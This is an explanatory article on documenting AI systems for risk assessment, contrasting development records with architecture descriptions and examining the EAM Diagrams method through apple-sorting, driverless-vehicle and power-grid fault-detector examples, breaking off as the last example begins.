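# AI Risk Assessment Before and After Deployment: Development Records and Architecture Descriptions

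## Why a trained system needs two descriptions

AI risk assessment means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, judging how likely and how bad that harm would be, and deciding whether to accept it. Assessors do this before a system goes into use and again while it runs, and both times they need a description of the system. A description of the finished product provides much of what they need to assess a payroll program, but not a system that contains machine learning, because much of that system's behaviour comes from a training process that ended before the system went into use.

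Assessors need two kinds of document. A development record explains how developers made a model: the data, the type of model, the training settings, the tests, and the reasons for each choice. An architecture description covers the system as it runs: its components, the data that flow between them, its safeguards and its fallbacks. An environment description accompanies both and covers the system's purpose, operating conditions, users, overseers and affected people. *EAM Diagrams*, by Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner, has one diagram for each of the three. The European Union's AI Act also calls for information on both how developers made high-risk systems and how those systems perform over their lifetime, according to a recital reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026).

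### Risk, hazard and the AI life cycle

The basic vocabulary comes from general safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

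ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly than Guide 51, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be a good effect. That definition suits a company board weighing an investment, but Guide 51's is more useful for asking who might get hurt, so "risk" has the Guide 51 meaning from here on. The two standards mostly agree on procedure. ISO (2018) divides risk assessment into identification (finding and describing risks), analysis (working out causes, likelihood, consequences and how well existing controls work) and evaluation (comparing the result with agreed criteria to decide whether to act). Guide 51 includes identification in analysis. ISO 31000 is due for replacement, and ISO's *Risk management* lists a third edition at committee-draft stage.

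Hazards can enter at any point in the AI life cycle. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, divide it into five stages:

1. scoping
2. data collection and preparation
3. modelling
4. evaluation and deployment
5. monitoring and maintenance

Other versions, such as the one in OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*, divide the same process slightly differently. Schnitzer's group made data a separate stage because so many hazards arise there. Guide 51 covers a product's life through disposal, so retirement belongs at the end of the last stage. Roughly, the development record covers data preparation, modelling and evaluation, and the architecture description covers what the developers then deploy and maintain.

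### How training produces a rule

Suppose a packing plant wants to pull bruised apples off a conveyor belt. An ordinary program would contain a rule that an engineer wrote, such as "reject any apple with more than 4 per cent brown skin". Anyone can find this rule in the code, and the engineer can explain why the limit is 4 per cent.

To train a model instead, the plant collects 10,000 photographs, and inspectors label each apple as bruised or sound. The developers split the photographs into three sets. The model learns its rule from the training set of 7,000. The developers use a validation set of 1,500 to compare versions of the model, and they don't use the test set, the remaining 1,500, until the end.

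Next the developers choose a model type. A very simple one takes a single number x, the percentage of brown skin in the photograph, and turns it into a probability p that the apple is bruised:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wx + b)))

The numbers w and b are the model's parameters. Both start at zero, which gives every apple a p of 0.5.

The loss function is the quantity that training minimizes. A common choice is −ln p for a bruised apple and −ln(1 − p) for a sound one. A bruised apple then adds 0.105 to the loss if its p is 0.9 and 2.3 if its p is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

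The optimiser is the procedure that changes the parameters, step by step, to reduce the loss. The simplest optimiser calculates the slope of the loss for each parameter and changes the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In this model the slope for w is (p − y)x, where y is 1 for a bruised apple and 0 for a sound one, and the slope for b is p − y. For a bruised apple with 4 per cent brown skin and a starting p of 0.5, the slope for w is (0.5 − 1) × 4 = −2 and the slope for b is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 0 to 0.2 and b from 0 to 0.05, which raises p for the same apple to 0.70. Training repeats this across all 7,000 photographs, many times over.

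The step size and the number of repetitions are hyperparameters, settings that the developers choose and the optimiser does not change. Developers usually train several versions with different hyperparameters and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. Because they selected it for that score, the score tends to overstate its performance, so the final evaluation uses the untouched test set. Evaluation also needs a suitable measure. If 5 per cent of the apples are bruised, a model that passes every apple is 95 per cent accurate but detects none of the bruised ones.

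Suppose training ends with w = 1.5 and b = −6. Then p crosses 0.5 at exactly 4 per cent brown skin, which matches the engineer's rule, although nobody wrote it. In a model this small, anyone can solve for the cut-off, but the running software doesn't contain the reason for it. The cut-off depends on which orchards supplied the apples, how strict the inspectors were and what the loss function penalised. A neural network that works on the raw photograph can have millions of parameters, and nobody can solve for a simple cut-off there either. Schnitzer and colleagues count it among the main challenges of AI risk assessment that a system's behaviour comes implicitly from large amounts of data, which makes the system hard to evaluate directly in operation.

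The model is also only one component of the AI system, which is everything that runs together to produce the output, including ordinary software. At the plant, the system consists of a camera, a program that crops the picture, the model, a threshold (reject when p exceeds 0.5), the controls for an arm that pushes rejected apples off the belt, and a fallback that sends all apples to human sorters when the camera fails.

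### The sources of risk differ

Suppose the plant wants to miss fewer bruised apples, because one can spoil a whole crate. The developers could retrain the model with a loss that weighs bruised apples ten times as heavily. That multiplies the model's odds of "bruised" by about ten, which adds ln 10, or 2.3, to b and lowers the cut-off from 4 per cent brown skin to about 2.5 per cent. Or the plant's engineers could keep the model as it is and lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.09, which also moves the cut-off to about 2.5 per cent. Nobody could tell from the apples going in and coming out whether the change was made in training or in the running system.

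In real cases, the cause of a fault is harder to identify. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard object-detection models recognise lighter-skinned pedestrians better than darker-skinned ones. The bias could have come from how the images were collected or prepared, from the loss function, or from the choice of performance measure. Observing the vehicle on the road would reveal that it misses darker-skinned pedestrians more often, but not which of these causes is responsible, and each has a different remedy. Other hazards do not exist until the system runs. If the packing plant starts buying a russet variety, whose healthy skin is brown, the model will reject sound fruit. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. When the difference develops over time, it is usually called drift.

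A harm that occurs after deployment can originate in development, for example in a dataset. Badly labelled photographs spoil crates only once the belt is running. In the March 2026 version of their database, *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Among the risks they could classify, 62 per cent occur after deployment and 13 per cent before it, with the remainder spanning both or giving no time. This coding records when a risk occurs, so the figures don't measure how many risks originate in development. *Astra* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI risks, sorts them by the stage where they originate and puts gaps in datasets under development. Slattery and colleagues also concede that their before-and-after categories are a simplification, since developers often retrain and update models in continuous cycles.

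ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives another reason for having both descriptions. It ranks the ways of reducing risk, with designing out the hazard first, adding guards and protective devices second, and giving users information last, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. An architecture description shows the guards but not whether the developers first tried to remove the hazard, for instance by collecting better data.

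### Different people hold the facts

Even inside one company, the person who knows how the labelling went is seldom the person who knows what happens when the camera fails. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, wrote separate documentation templates for data, models and applications for this reason. Data teams fill in provenance and labelling, model teams fill in training settings and performance, and application teams fill in intended use, limitations and user interaction. (The data and model templates together make up a development record.)

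The gap in knowledge is wider between companies. The provider places a system or model on the market, the deployer uses the system, and the integrator builds someone else's model into a system. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that an integrator working with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others build on, may have no access to its training set-up or data. The OECD says each should be accountable according to its role, context and ability to act. If a single document combined both descriptions, at least one company would have to vouch for facts it cannot check.

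Keeping the two descriptions separate also avoids repeating the account of the training, since one dataset can be used to train many models and one model can be used in many systems. If the apple model is deployed in forty plants, there should be forty architecture descriptions but only one development record.

Existing templates for describing software architecture do little to fill the gap. In *RAD-AI*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) extended the widely used arc42 and C4 templates to cover AI, then asked six practitioners to score the original and extended versions against the AI Act's documentation requirements. For training methods, the most common score was zero on both originals. Even the extended versions got only partial marks, because that information needs documents beyond an architecture description. The panel was small, and Larsen and Moghaddam devised the scoring categories themselves.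 Still, they set out to improve architecture documents and found that training needs a separate record, which is decent evidence for keeping one.

### The facts change at different speeds

The data, loss function and test results of a finished training run don't change, so the record of them should change only to correct a mistake. The system around the model may change every week, as engineers adjust a threshold or swap a camera. Larsen and Moghaddam describe training cycles and software releases as following different schedules. In their hypothetical city transport network, a route-planning model lasts about 12 months before a full refit, but retraining starts early if the average error stays above 5.5 minutes for three days in a row, regardless of the software release schedule.

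A system's surroundings can also change while the system itself stays the same. At the ride-hailing company Uber, according to Larsen and Moghaddam, an automated tool cut the time it took to notice drift in data from 45 days to 2. Until the drift is noticed, the development record is still accurate, but its test results describe conditions that have since changed.

Changes after release can bring new risk. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), on incident response for advanced models, warns about incremental updates that skip the assessment the original release went through. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that few system cards (public summaries of a system's design and safety) log failures, drift and fixes over time, and argues for "living" cards. Lucaj and colleagues would rather freeze each version of a document, so that an auditor can reconstruct past results. The two approaches are compatible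 if every change produces a new version and the old ones stay on file. Describing development and architecture in separate documents makes this less work, because a new threshold then requires a new architecture description but no change to the account of the data.

The development record and the architecture description differ in what they describe, and either can be written before or after deployment. The plant should find out before the first shift whether its human sorters can cope with a full belt when the camera fails, and assessing that fallback requires a description of it. Each retraining after release adds another development record. A system that learns continuously in use is harder to document this way because its training never quite ends. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams assume a strict division between development and operation, and suggest adding a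 level that sets out the plan for continued learning.

### What splitting can lose

The main objection to splitting the description between two documents with different owners is that both can be correct while the cause of a failure lies in the combination of what they describe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes system safety engineering as taking into account all the parts of a system and its context.

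At the apple plant, the engineers have lowered the threshold to 0.09 to catch more bruises. Months later the developers, also worried about missed bruises, retrain the model with the tenfold loss and send the plant the new version. Either change alone would put the cut-off at 2.5 per cent brown skin, but together they lower it to about 0.9 per cent, and the arm starts throwing away good fruit. The development record lists the new loss and the architecture description lists the threshold, both correctly, but someone has to read the two together to see that the same correction has been made twice.

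Linking the two documents works better than copying everything into both, because copies fall out of date separately. Eight of the 15 people whom Lucaj and colleagues interviewed about their templates were already worried about duplication. In Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, the architecture description includes a registry that lists each model's version, hyperparameters, last retraining date, main evaluation measure with the minimum acceptable score, and a hash of the training dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file; if anyone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a similar check on the model itself, in which auditors verify cryptographically that the version in production is the one that went through safety evaluation, since otherwise a good test result may belong to a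 different model.

Links also help people decide what to test. Lucaj and colleagues document a model that extracts a customer's silhouette from photographs so that a shop can recommend clothing sizes. The model is slightly less accurate for some body shapes, though even for those its average error is smaller than the typical error of a trained person with a tape measure. But small errors can grow as they pass through later components, so the model's documentation gives the system's developers a reason to test the whole chain for those body shapes.

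In Lucaj and colleagues' scheme, an application's document must refer to its models and datasets, but references from those back to the application, in a section for known uses, are optional. That looks like the weak point. A developer who discovers that a batch of photographs had the wrong labels needs to know which plants are running the resulting model, and can find out only from the optional references. Busy people will not maintain these by hand for long. Some of the interviewees said that developers would mainly log what their tools generate automatically as they code. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) likewise says that the engineering pipeline should produce documentation, and that its records of where data came from should be the basis for audits.

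Links between an architecture description and a development record work best when one organisation holds both. An integrator can record the exact version of a bought-in model but may have no right to see its development record. The version number is then useful mainly to the provider, who can trace a reported failure to a training run if the integrator passes the report on.

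## EAM Diagrams: a driverless vehicle described in three parts

EAM Diagrams is a method for drawing AI systems that separates training from operation. EAM stands for Environment, Architecture and Modeling, the names of its three diagrams. Schnitzer and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich presented the method at a symposium on AI assessment in 2024 and published it in 2025. The Modeling Diagram covers most of what belongs in a development record.

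The diagrams provide input for risk assessment methods that engineers already use. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, engineers need a list of the system's parts so they can ask how each one could fail and what would follow. Schnitzer and colleagues found existing formats for describing single datasets, single models and ordinary software, but none designed to describe a whole AI system for risk assessment.

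### Five requirements

To find out what such a description needs, the researchers assessed the risks of AI applications through unstructured interviews with data scientists, meaning conversations without a fixed list of questions. They came away with five requirements:

1. Flexibility: the format has to suit very different AI systems.
2. Reproducibility: two people who describe the same system should produce nearly the same description.
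3. Integration with risk assessment: an assessor must be able to assign each source of risk to a part of the system.
4. Grounding in best practice: the format should build on notations and documents that assessors already know.
5. AI-specific characteristics: the description has to cover what sets machine learning apart, above all its dependence on data.

The third requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. When Schnitzer's group earlier listed 24 AI hazards, it found that some belong to a dataset or a model and others to the system as a whole. Risk also depends on the surroundings. Doors along the edge of a station platform make a driverless train much less likely to hit anyone, though they are not part of the train. A fault can also be addressed somewhere other than where it arose. If a detector misses people in the dark because most of its training photographs were taken by day, the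 operator might choose brighter headlights or a lower speed limit at night.

The first two requirements are hard to satisfy together, because two people can easily fill in a format differently if it is loose enough to describe both a chatbot and a train. Schnitzer and colleagues try to satisfy both by fixing the kinds of element a diagram contains and leaving open what people write in them.

The paper doesn't report how many data scientists took part or what they worked on. The researchers also acted as the assessors in these conversations, so the five requirements mostly reflect what one team found it needed. The requirements are sensible, but another team might well have added to them. For instance, they don't cover version numbers or who vouches for each fact, and both matter a great deal once several companies are involved.

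### What the method takes from C4

The idea of describing a system at several levels comes from the C4 model, a way of drawing ordinary software. Its creator, Brown, describes four main diagrams in *The C4 model for visualising software architecture*. The first shows the system among its users and neighbouring systems. The second shows the applications and data stores inside the system, the third shows the components inside one of those, and the fourth shows the code of one component. The C4 model website compares this to zooming in on an online map.

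The Environment Diagram corresponds roughly to C4's first level and the Architecture Diagram to the middle two. Zooming in further works for ordinary software because the most detailed level shows the rules a programmer wrote, but a neural network has no such rules. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use the third diagram to describe the process that gave the parameters their values.

### The Environment Diagram

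The running example is a driverless vehicle that monitors its surroundings with a camera. The AI system under assessment is the part that detects people in danger zones, such as the area in front of the vehicle, and sends commands to the control system so that the vehicle can respond.

The diagrams depend on where the system's boundary lies. Schnitzer and colleagues count only software as the AI system and treat everything else, including sensors, as its environment, so the vehicle's camera and brakes are outside the system. By the same rule, the camera and sorting arm at the apple plant would move into the environment description.

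The Environment Diagram has five kinds of element. The first is the intended purpose, written in text and as concretely as possible. Being concrete matters most for a system built on a foundation model, since the same model can draft party invitations or summarise medical notes, with very different risks. The second is the operating conditions. A question-answering system may need only a line about the maximum length of a question. Car and railway engineers set out the conditions in which a vehicle may drive in a long separate document called an operational design domain, and the diagram can refer to it.

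Next, the method calls for listing every interface through which the system receives input. For the person detector, this includes the type of camera, because a camera that performs badly in low light limits every later stage. It would be wise to list output interfaces too, because a correct command to brake is useless if the vehicle's control system misreads it.

The fourth element is the input and output data, with their modality, such as image, text or sound. Knowing the modality lets an assessor rule out some risks; for example, a system that can only answer yes or no can't generate a paragraph of false text.

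The last element is the people who use the system, oversee it or are affected by its output. An assessor looks at who the users are because trained staff and the general public misuse a system in different ways. The diagram should show whether overseers understand the system's limits and have an interface that lets them step in. The people affected by the vehicle include passengers and anyone near the road, and the assessor needs to know roughly how many there are.

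### The Architecture Diagram and its rules

The Architecture Diagram shows the path of data through the running system, from input to output, and does not include training. It contains components, which transform data, and data elements, which are the data themselves.

Components are divided into machine-learning models and all others, such as a program that resizes images, a database or a connection to another service. Data elements come in four types. Input data come from the environment, and output data go to it. Intermediate data pass from one component to another. AI system data are fixed material that the system uses while running, such as a table of settings or the documents that a chatbot searches for answers. Each component needs at least a description of its function, and each data element a description and a modality.

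Five rules determine how these connect:

1. Every component receives at least one data element and produces at least one.
2. Every intermediate data element comes out of one component and goes into another.
3. No component produces input data or AI system data.
4. No component receives output data.
5. Arrows run only between data and components, never from data to data or from component to component.

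Schnitzer and colleagues also state the rules mathematically, as conditions on a directed graph G = (V, E). V is the set of nodes and E the set of arrows, each written as a pair (start, end). In(v) is the number of nodes with an arrow into v, and Out(v) the number of nodes that v has an arrow to. The conditions are:

- V = Vc ∪ Vd, where Vc holds the components, Vd holds the data elements, and no node is in both.
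- Vd = Vin ∪ Vi ∪ Vs ∪ Vout (input, intermediate, system and output data), again without overlap.
- Every arrow belongs to (Vd × Vc) ∪ (Vc × Vd), so it joins a data element to a component or a component to a data element.
- Out(v) > 0 for every component.
- In(v) = 0 for all input data and system data.
- Out(v) = 0 for all output data.
- In(v) > 0 and Out(v) > 0 for all intermediate data.

The two versions differ slightly. Rule 1 requires every component to receive something, but the graph conditions require only that it produce something. Software that checked diagrams against the graph conditions alone would accept a component that produces output without receiving any input.

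### The person detector as a graph

The vehicle's system could have the following four components:

| Component | Type | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image preparation | Ordinary software | Camera image | Prepared image |
| Person detector | Machine-learning model | Prepared image | Person boxes |
| Zone detector | Machine-learning model | Prepared image | Danger zone |
| Decision program | Ordinary software | Person boxes, danger zone, settings | Control command |

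The person boxes are rectangles around each person the model finds, and each has a confidence score between 0 and 1. The decision program ignores boxes that score below the minimum in the settings, say 0.6. If a remaining box overlaps the danger zone, the program sends a brake command.

This makes a graph with ten nodes (four components and six data elements) and ten arrows. All four components receive and produce data, which satisfies rule 1. The three intermediate data elements are the prepared image, the person boxes and the danger zone. Each comes out of one component and goes into another, as rule 2 requires. The prepared image goes into two. No arrow leads into the camera image or the settings (rule 3), and none leaves the control command (rule 4). Every arrow has data at one end and a component at the other (rule 5). The graph conditions also hold. The decision program, for example,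 has In = 3 and Out = 1.

Suppose an engineer leaves out the person boxes and draws an arrow straight from the person detector to the decision program. That arrow joins two components, so it breaks rule 5 and the third graph condition. The missing element is where the engineer would have recorded that each box has a score. Without it, an assessor may never think to ask what happens to a person whom the model detects with a score of 0.55.

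The rules also allow other faulty diagrams. Suppose the engineer adds a second output, an alert to a remote supervisor, and forgets to connect it to anything. The diagram would still pass, because no rule requires a component to produce each output, and it would appear to contain a safeguard that doesn't exist. A diagram with an input that no component uses would also pass. Three more conditions would rule out these errors: In(v) > 0 for every component, In(v) > 0 for all output data, and Out(v) > 0 for all input and system data.

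A harder problem is that the rules don't fix the level of detail. A graph with one component, which receives the camera image and produces the control command, satisfies every rule. The definitions discourage this, since each machine-learning model should be its own component. But one engineer can draw the decision program as a single box and another can split it into four, and both diagrams will be correct. This weakens the claim that the rules guarantee reproducible descriptions.

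The diagram also has no designated place for timing or fallbacks, so it shows an output that arrives two seconds late the same way as one that arrives at once. Larsen and Moghaddam partly address this in their extension of the arc42 template. Wherever a model's output passes to ordinary software, they attach a note giving the type of output, the confidence and speed it must achieve, how often the model changes, and what takes over if it fails (a fixed rule, the last good result or a person). The same note would fit easily into the descriptions in an Architecture Diagram, though the EAM method doesn't require it.

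### The Modeling Diagram

The Modeling Diagram shows how the developers made a model. Its arrows give the order of the steps. The vehicle would need one Modeling Diagram for the person detector and another for the zone detector.

It begins with the training, validation and test data. For each set, the diagram should list facts relevant to risk, such as its size and how the examples are distributed. For the person detector, these could include how many images show people at night, in wheelchairs or half hidden behind parked cars. If the developers have filled in a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset, the diagram can refer to it.

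The diagram next covers the training choices, which are the type of model and its internal structure, the hyperparameters, the loss function and the optimiser. For instance, the developers might have chosen a neural network that draws boxes around people, with a loss that penalises missed people and badly placed boxes. The diagram then lists the performance measures, any special tests, such as robustness tests, and the results of the evaluation. This part can refer to a model card, a short public summary of a model's uses and test results.

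The method explicitly covers these choices but not the reasons for them, which an assessor often needs more. Larsen and Moghaddam's template for recording decisions records reasons better. In their example of a city route planner, the record lists the three types of model the developers considered. The developers chose gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, over a neural network because a public transport service must be able to explain its predictions. The record also notes that the trees handle sequences less well.

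The last kind of element is the decision point, where developers look at a result and may return to an earlier step. Suppose the person detector finds 97 per cent of the people in the validation images and the team wanted 99. An arrow leads back to the hyperparameters, or further back to the data if most of the missed people are in night images.

Assessors should check where these arrows start. An arrow leading back from validation is normal. If one leads back from the final test, the test set has become a second validation set, and its score will overstate the model's performance. The diagram shows that a return was possible but not how often it happened. A count beside each arrow would help, because going back once is very different from going back forty times.

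Schnitzer and colleagues ask for comprehensive documentation instead of setting strict rules for this diagram, because training varies too much. The person detector learns from labelled images, but other models find patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning models learn from rewards for their actions and may have no fixed dataset. A rule suited to the first kind of training would exclude good diagrams of the other two.

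That is understandable, but it leaves the description of training as the least standardised of the three, even though training is the hardest part for an assessor to reconstruct from the running system. A few weak rules still seem possible, such as requiring at least two arrows out of every decision point and a record of the data used in every evaluation.

### Tracing a missed pedestrian

Suppose a man steps out from between two parked vans at dusk and the vehicle fails to brake. If the vehicle keeps recordings, an investigator can follow the Architecture Diagram from the camera image and look for the first point where something went wrong. The diagram's intermediate data elements are what the vehicle should record.

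| What the recordings show | Diagram to consult | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The man is not visible in the camera image | Environment | Type of camera, permitted light and weather |
| He is visible there but missing from the prepared image | Architecture | How the software crops and resizes images |
| He is in the prepared image but has no box | Modeling, for the person detector | Training images, labels, loss function, tests |
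| He has a box with a score of 0.55 | Architecture, then Modeling | The minimum score, then why his score was low |
| His box is fine but the danger zone is too small | Modeling, for the zone detector | How developers defined and labelled danger zones |
| The system sent the command but the vehicle did not brake | Environment | The interface with the vehicle's control system |

The fourth case needs two diagrams because the minimum score of 0.6 is in the settings, while the reason the model was unsure about the man is in its training. With a minimum of 0.5, the vehicle would have detected him, but it could also brake for shadows.

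In the third case, the right diagram still leaves several possible causes, such as too few training images at dusk, missing labels for half-hidden people, or test results averaged over day and night. Choosing between them requires an experiment.

Some suitable experiments appear in Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, a separate method for gathering evidence that a system is safe. The example there is a model that marks the track in camera images from a driverless regional train. Even the labels for that are less obvious than they seem, because one person may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. To measure how much such errors matter, the researchers propose training two copies of a model in the same way, one on accurate labels and one on labels with deliberate errors. Both then take the same test, which has accurate labels.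 The labels pass if

|PI(F_acc, D_test) − PI(F_inacc, D_test)| ≤ ε

where F_acc and F_inacc are the two copies, D_test is the test set, PI is the chosen performance measure and ε is the largest gap the team will accept. For the person detector, the deliberate error could be removing the labels of half-hidden people. If the copy trained on those labels misses many more of them, labelling becomes a strong suspect.

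In the same study, the model must reach a separate pass mark under each difficult condition, such as poor light, bad weather, dust on the lens or a partly blocked view. This prevents a good daytime score from offsetting a bad one at dusk in an overall average. Schnitzer and colleagues leave it to a team of safety, AI and railway experts to set the pass marks.

### The evidence for the method

Schnitzer and colleagues evaluated EAM Diagrams by comparing them with two alternatives on their own five requirements. One was C4. The other was AI FactSheets, a method for documenting a whole AI system or service through guiding questions in seven steps. They gave each a tick or a cross:

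| Requirement | EAM Diagrams | C4 | AI FactSheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Reproducibility | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Integration with risk assessment | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Grounding in best practice | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AI-specific characteristics | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

The same three people chose the requirements, designed a method to meet them and then assessed it, so the method's full column of ticks isn't very informative. The crosses for C4 are more believable because others have found something similar. Practitioners in Larsen and Moghaddam's study gave plain C4 an average of 5.2 points out of 20, and their most common score was zero in five of the ten categories, including risk management.

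There is less evidence for the cross given to AI FactSheets. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that FactSheets serve every kind of reader and so neglect the needs of risk assessors. That may be true, but the paper reports no trial with independent assessors, so it doesn't show whether a FactSheet or an EAM Diagram of the same system would lead them to more of the risks. Reproducibility would be easy to test by asking two engineers to draw the same system separately and comparing the graphs.

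No such trial appears to have followed. Larsen and Moghaddam also built on C4 and surveyed related work in 2026, but they don't mention EAM Diagrams. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) reports a trial with 78 practitioners at a large company, but of a different tool, a web questionnaire for working out which of the AI Act's risk categories a system belongs to. Participants struggled to say what counted as "the system" when it was still in development or had several uses. When asked about prohibited purposes, several answered based on how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use. People filling in an Environment Diagram could easily have the same two problems.

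The best evidence that diagrams of this sort help comes from software security. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) asked 24 master's students questions about two applications, one a week, such as which service handled authorisation and whether certain connections used encryption. Everyone had the source code and a short description. Half also had a data-flow diagram in the first week, and the other half had one in the second. Students scored an average of 6.75 points out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025).

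That is a large effect, but it doesn't transfer directly to EAM Diagrams. The students answered questions about facts that were easy to see in the diagrams, such as which services are connected. Finding a risk that nobody has written down is a different skill. A program had also extracted those diagrams from the code, whereas people draw EAM Diagrams by hand and can get them wrong. Each element in the diagrams was also linked to the code behind it, and students who said they used the links gave much better evidence for their answers. Students chose whether to use the links, so the keener ones may have used them more. This result is still a reason to link each box in an EAM Diagram to the code, datasheet or test report it summarises.

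*Towards Supporting AI System Engineering with an Extended Boxology Notation*, by Ekaputra, Prock and Kiesling, presents BEAM, a rival notation that also shows AI systems as a flow of data and has had more use in practice. Student teams used it to draw about 25 systems for industry projects, and the researchers held modelling workshops with seven companies. In a small survey, students, teachers and industry partners gave BEAM an average rating of 3 for both usefulness and ease of use, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7. They rated it slightly better, at 2, for helping people discuss their designs. These are opinions gathered by BEAM's inventors, and they don't show whether it helped anyone find more risks.

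BEAM differs from EAM Diagrams in two ways that matter to an assessor. First, its notation has symbols for both training and use, so one drawing can contain both. That makes it easier to trace a bad output to a bad dataset, but the drawing goes out of date whenever training or use changes. Second, BEAM has symbols for risks and the measures against them, which people attach to parts of the system. Its data format records where a risk comes from separately from where it shows up, and a short query can list every risk that has no measure against it. The third EAM requirement is that assessors can assign risks to parts, but the diagrams have no symbol for a risk, so assessors have to record those assignments elsewhere.

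### Two limits that the authors concede

The first limit concerns systems that keep learning in use. If the vehicle stored difficult images during the day and retrained its person detector every night, the Modeling Diagram would be out of date by morning. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest an extra diagram for such cases but haven't designed it. Medical device regulators, however, have had to work out what a plan for continued learning should contain.

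The second limit is missing information about bought-in models, which can affect products such as a recruitment tool built on another company's language model. Schnitzer and colleagues reply, correctly, that every kind of AI documentation has this problem, but that doesn't help the assessor much. The method has no standard way to mark a fact as unknown. It needs one, because an assessor who finds an empty box can't tell whether the company asked and got no answer or never asked.

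## A list of 24 AI hazards, tried on a power-grid fault detector

An EAM Diagram shows an assessor the parts of a system but not what tends to go wrong with them. Schnitzer's group had already published a list of typical AI hazards in 2023, as part of a framework called AI Hazard Management. They gathered 24 hazards from research papers and standards. The idea comes from preliminary hazard analysis, in which engineers start from a list of hazards typical of a kind of product, such as the one in an annex to the European Union's machinery directive.

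They use "hazard" a little differently from Guide 51, to mean an underlying reason why an AI system fails to do what its designers intended. This lets them include things like poor documentation, which doesn't injure anyone by itself.

### Three tags for each hazard

Every hazard on the list has three tags. The first gives the life cycle stages in which the hazard arises, so the team knows when to act.

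The second tag is the kind of hazard, which determines how to deal with it. Technical hazards can be measured and have known remedies. One example is overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Socio-technical hazards such as discrimination can be measured too, but people have to decide which measurement matches their idea of fairness. Procedural hazards come from what people do, or fail to do, during development and are hard to measure.

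The third tag is the level, which suggests who should act. The AI system is again only the software, and the AI application also includes the hardware and surroundings. A developer can take the lead on a system-level hazard, but handling an application-level hazard also requires people who know the field. Nineteen of the hazards are at system level and five are at application level.

The table sorts all 24 by stage and kind.

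| Stages | Technical (11) | Socio-technical (3) | Procedural (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only scoping, data or modelling (16) | Wrong labels; data poisoning; unrepresentative data; problems with synthetic data; over- and underfitting; unreliability in rare cases; lack of robustness; poor estimates of confidence | Discriminatory data bias; harm to privacy; lack of explainability | Insufficient development documentation; untrustworthy data source; poor understanding of the data; badly split data; poor model design choices |
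| Both scoping and operation (5) | None | None | Inadequate description of operating conditions; wrong degree of automation; badly planned performance requirements; wrong degree of transparency to users; missing hardware requirements |
| Only evaluation and deployment, or later (3) | Operational data unlike the test data; data drift; concept drift | None | None |

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone slips harmful examples into the training set. Concept drift, unlike data drift, is a change in the relationship between inputs and the right answer.

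### What the count shows

Two-thirds of the hazards arise only while people are planning the system, preparing data or building the model. The five in the middle row also begin during that work. For example, a team decides during scoping how much the system may do without a person, and that decision affects users for as long as the system runs. So an assessor who looks only at the running system will miss the start of 21 of the 24 hazards. The database that Slattery and colleagues compiled places more risks after deployment than before it, but only because it sorts risks by when they occur rather than when they begin.

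The exact share is not very meaningful, because it depends on how finely the list divides hazards. Eight hazards belong to the data stage alone. If the list combined them into one "bad data" entry, the early group would shrink from 16 of 24 to 9 of 17, or just over half. Some tags are also debatable. Data poisoning is tagged only for data preparation, but an attacker could also poison a system that retrains on data it collects in use.

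The count also doesn't measure how often each hazard causes problems or how severe they are. Wrong labels and data drift get one entry each, even if one causes a hundred times as many accidents as the other. Measuring frequency and severity would require analyzing many well-investigated incidents, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes that kind of analysis as still in its early stages.

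*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) comes closest to a frequency count. It sorts 150 production incidents by where the system failed. In 81 of them, the failure was in the use of outside tools, the coordination of components or the connections between components. Typical cases were a slow service that delayed everything waiting for it and a program that retried the same step forever. Neither is on the list of 24 hazards. But the paper includes only incidents from systems with at least two AI components, so failures between components were bound to be common.

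Practitioners in one survey put more weight on early stages. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) collected 139 answers about the most critical cause of project failure. The most common answer was difficulty understanding the problem, followed by data quality. The survey counted a project as failed if it produced no release or was cancelled for poor results. A cancelled project harms nobody outside the company, so the survey is weak evidence about risk.

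### The fault detector

Schnitzer and colleagues tried the framework on software that looks for high-impedance ground faults in power grids. These faults happen when a live wire touches something that conducts poorly, such as a tree branch or dry soil. Ordinary protection cuts the power when it measures an unusually large current, but the current in these faults is too small, so the wire stays live and can start a wildfire or kill someone who touches it.

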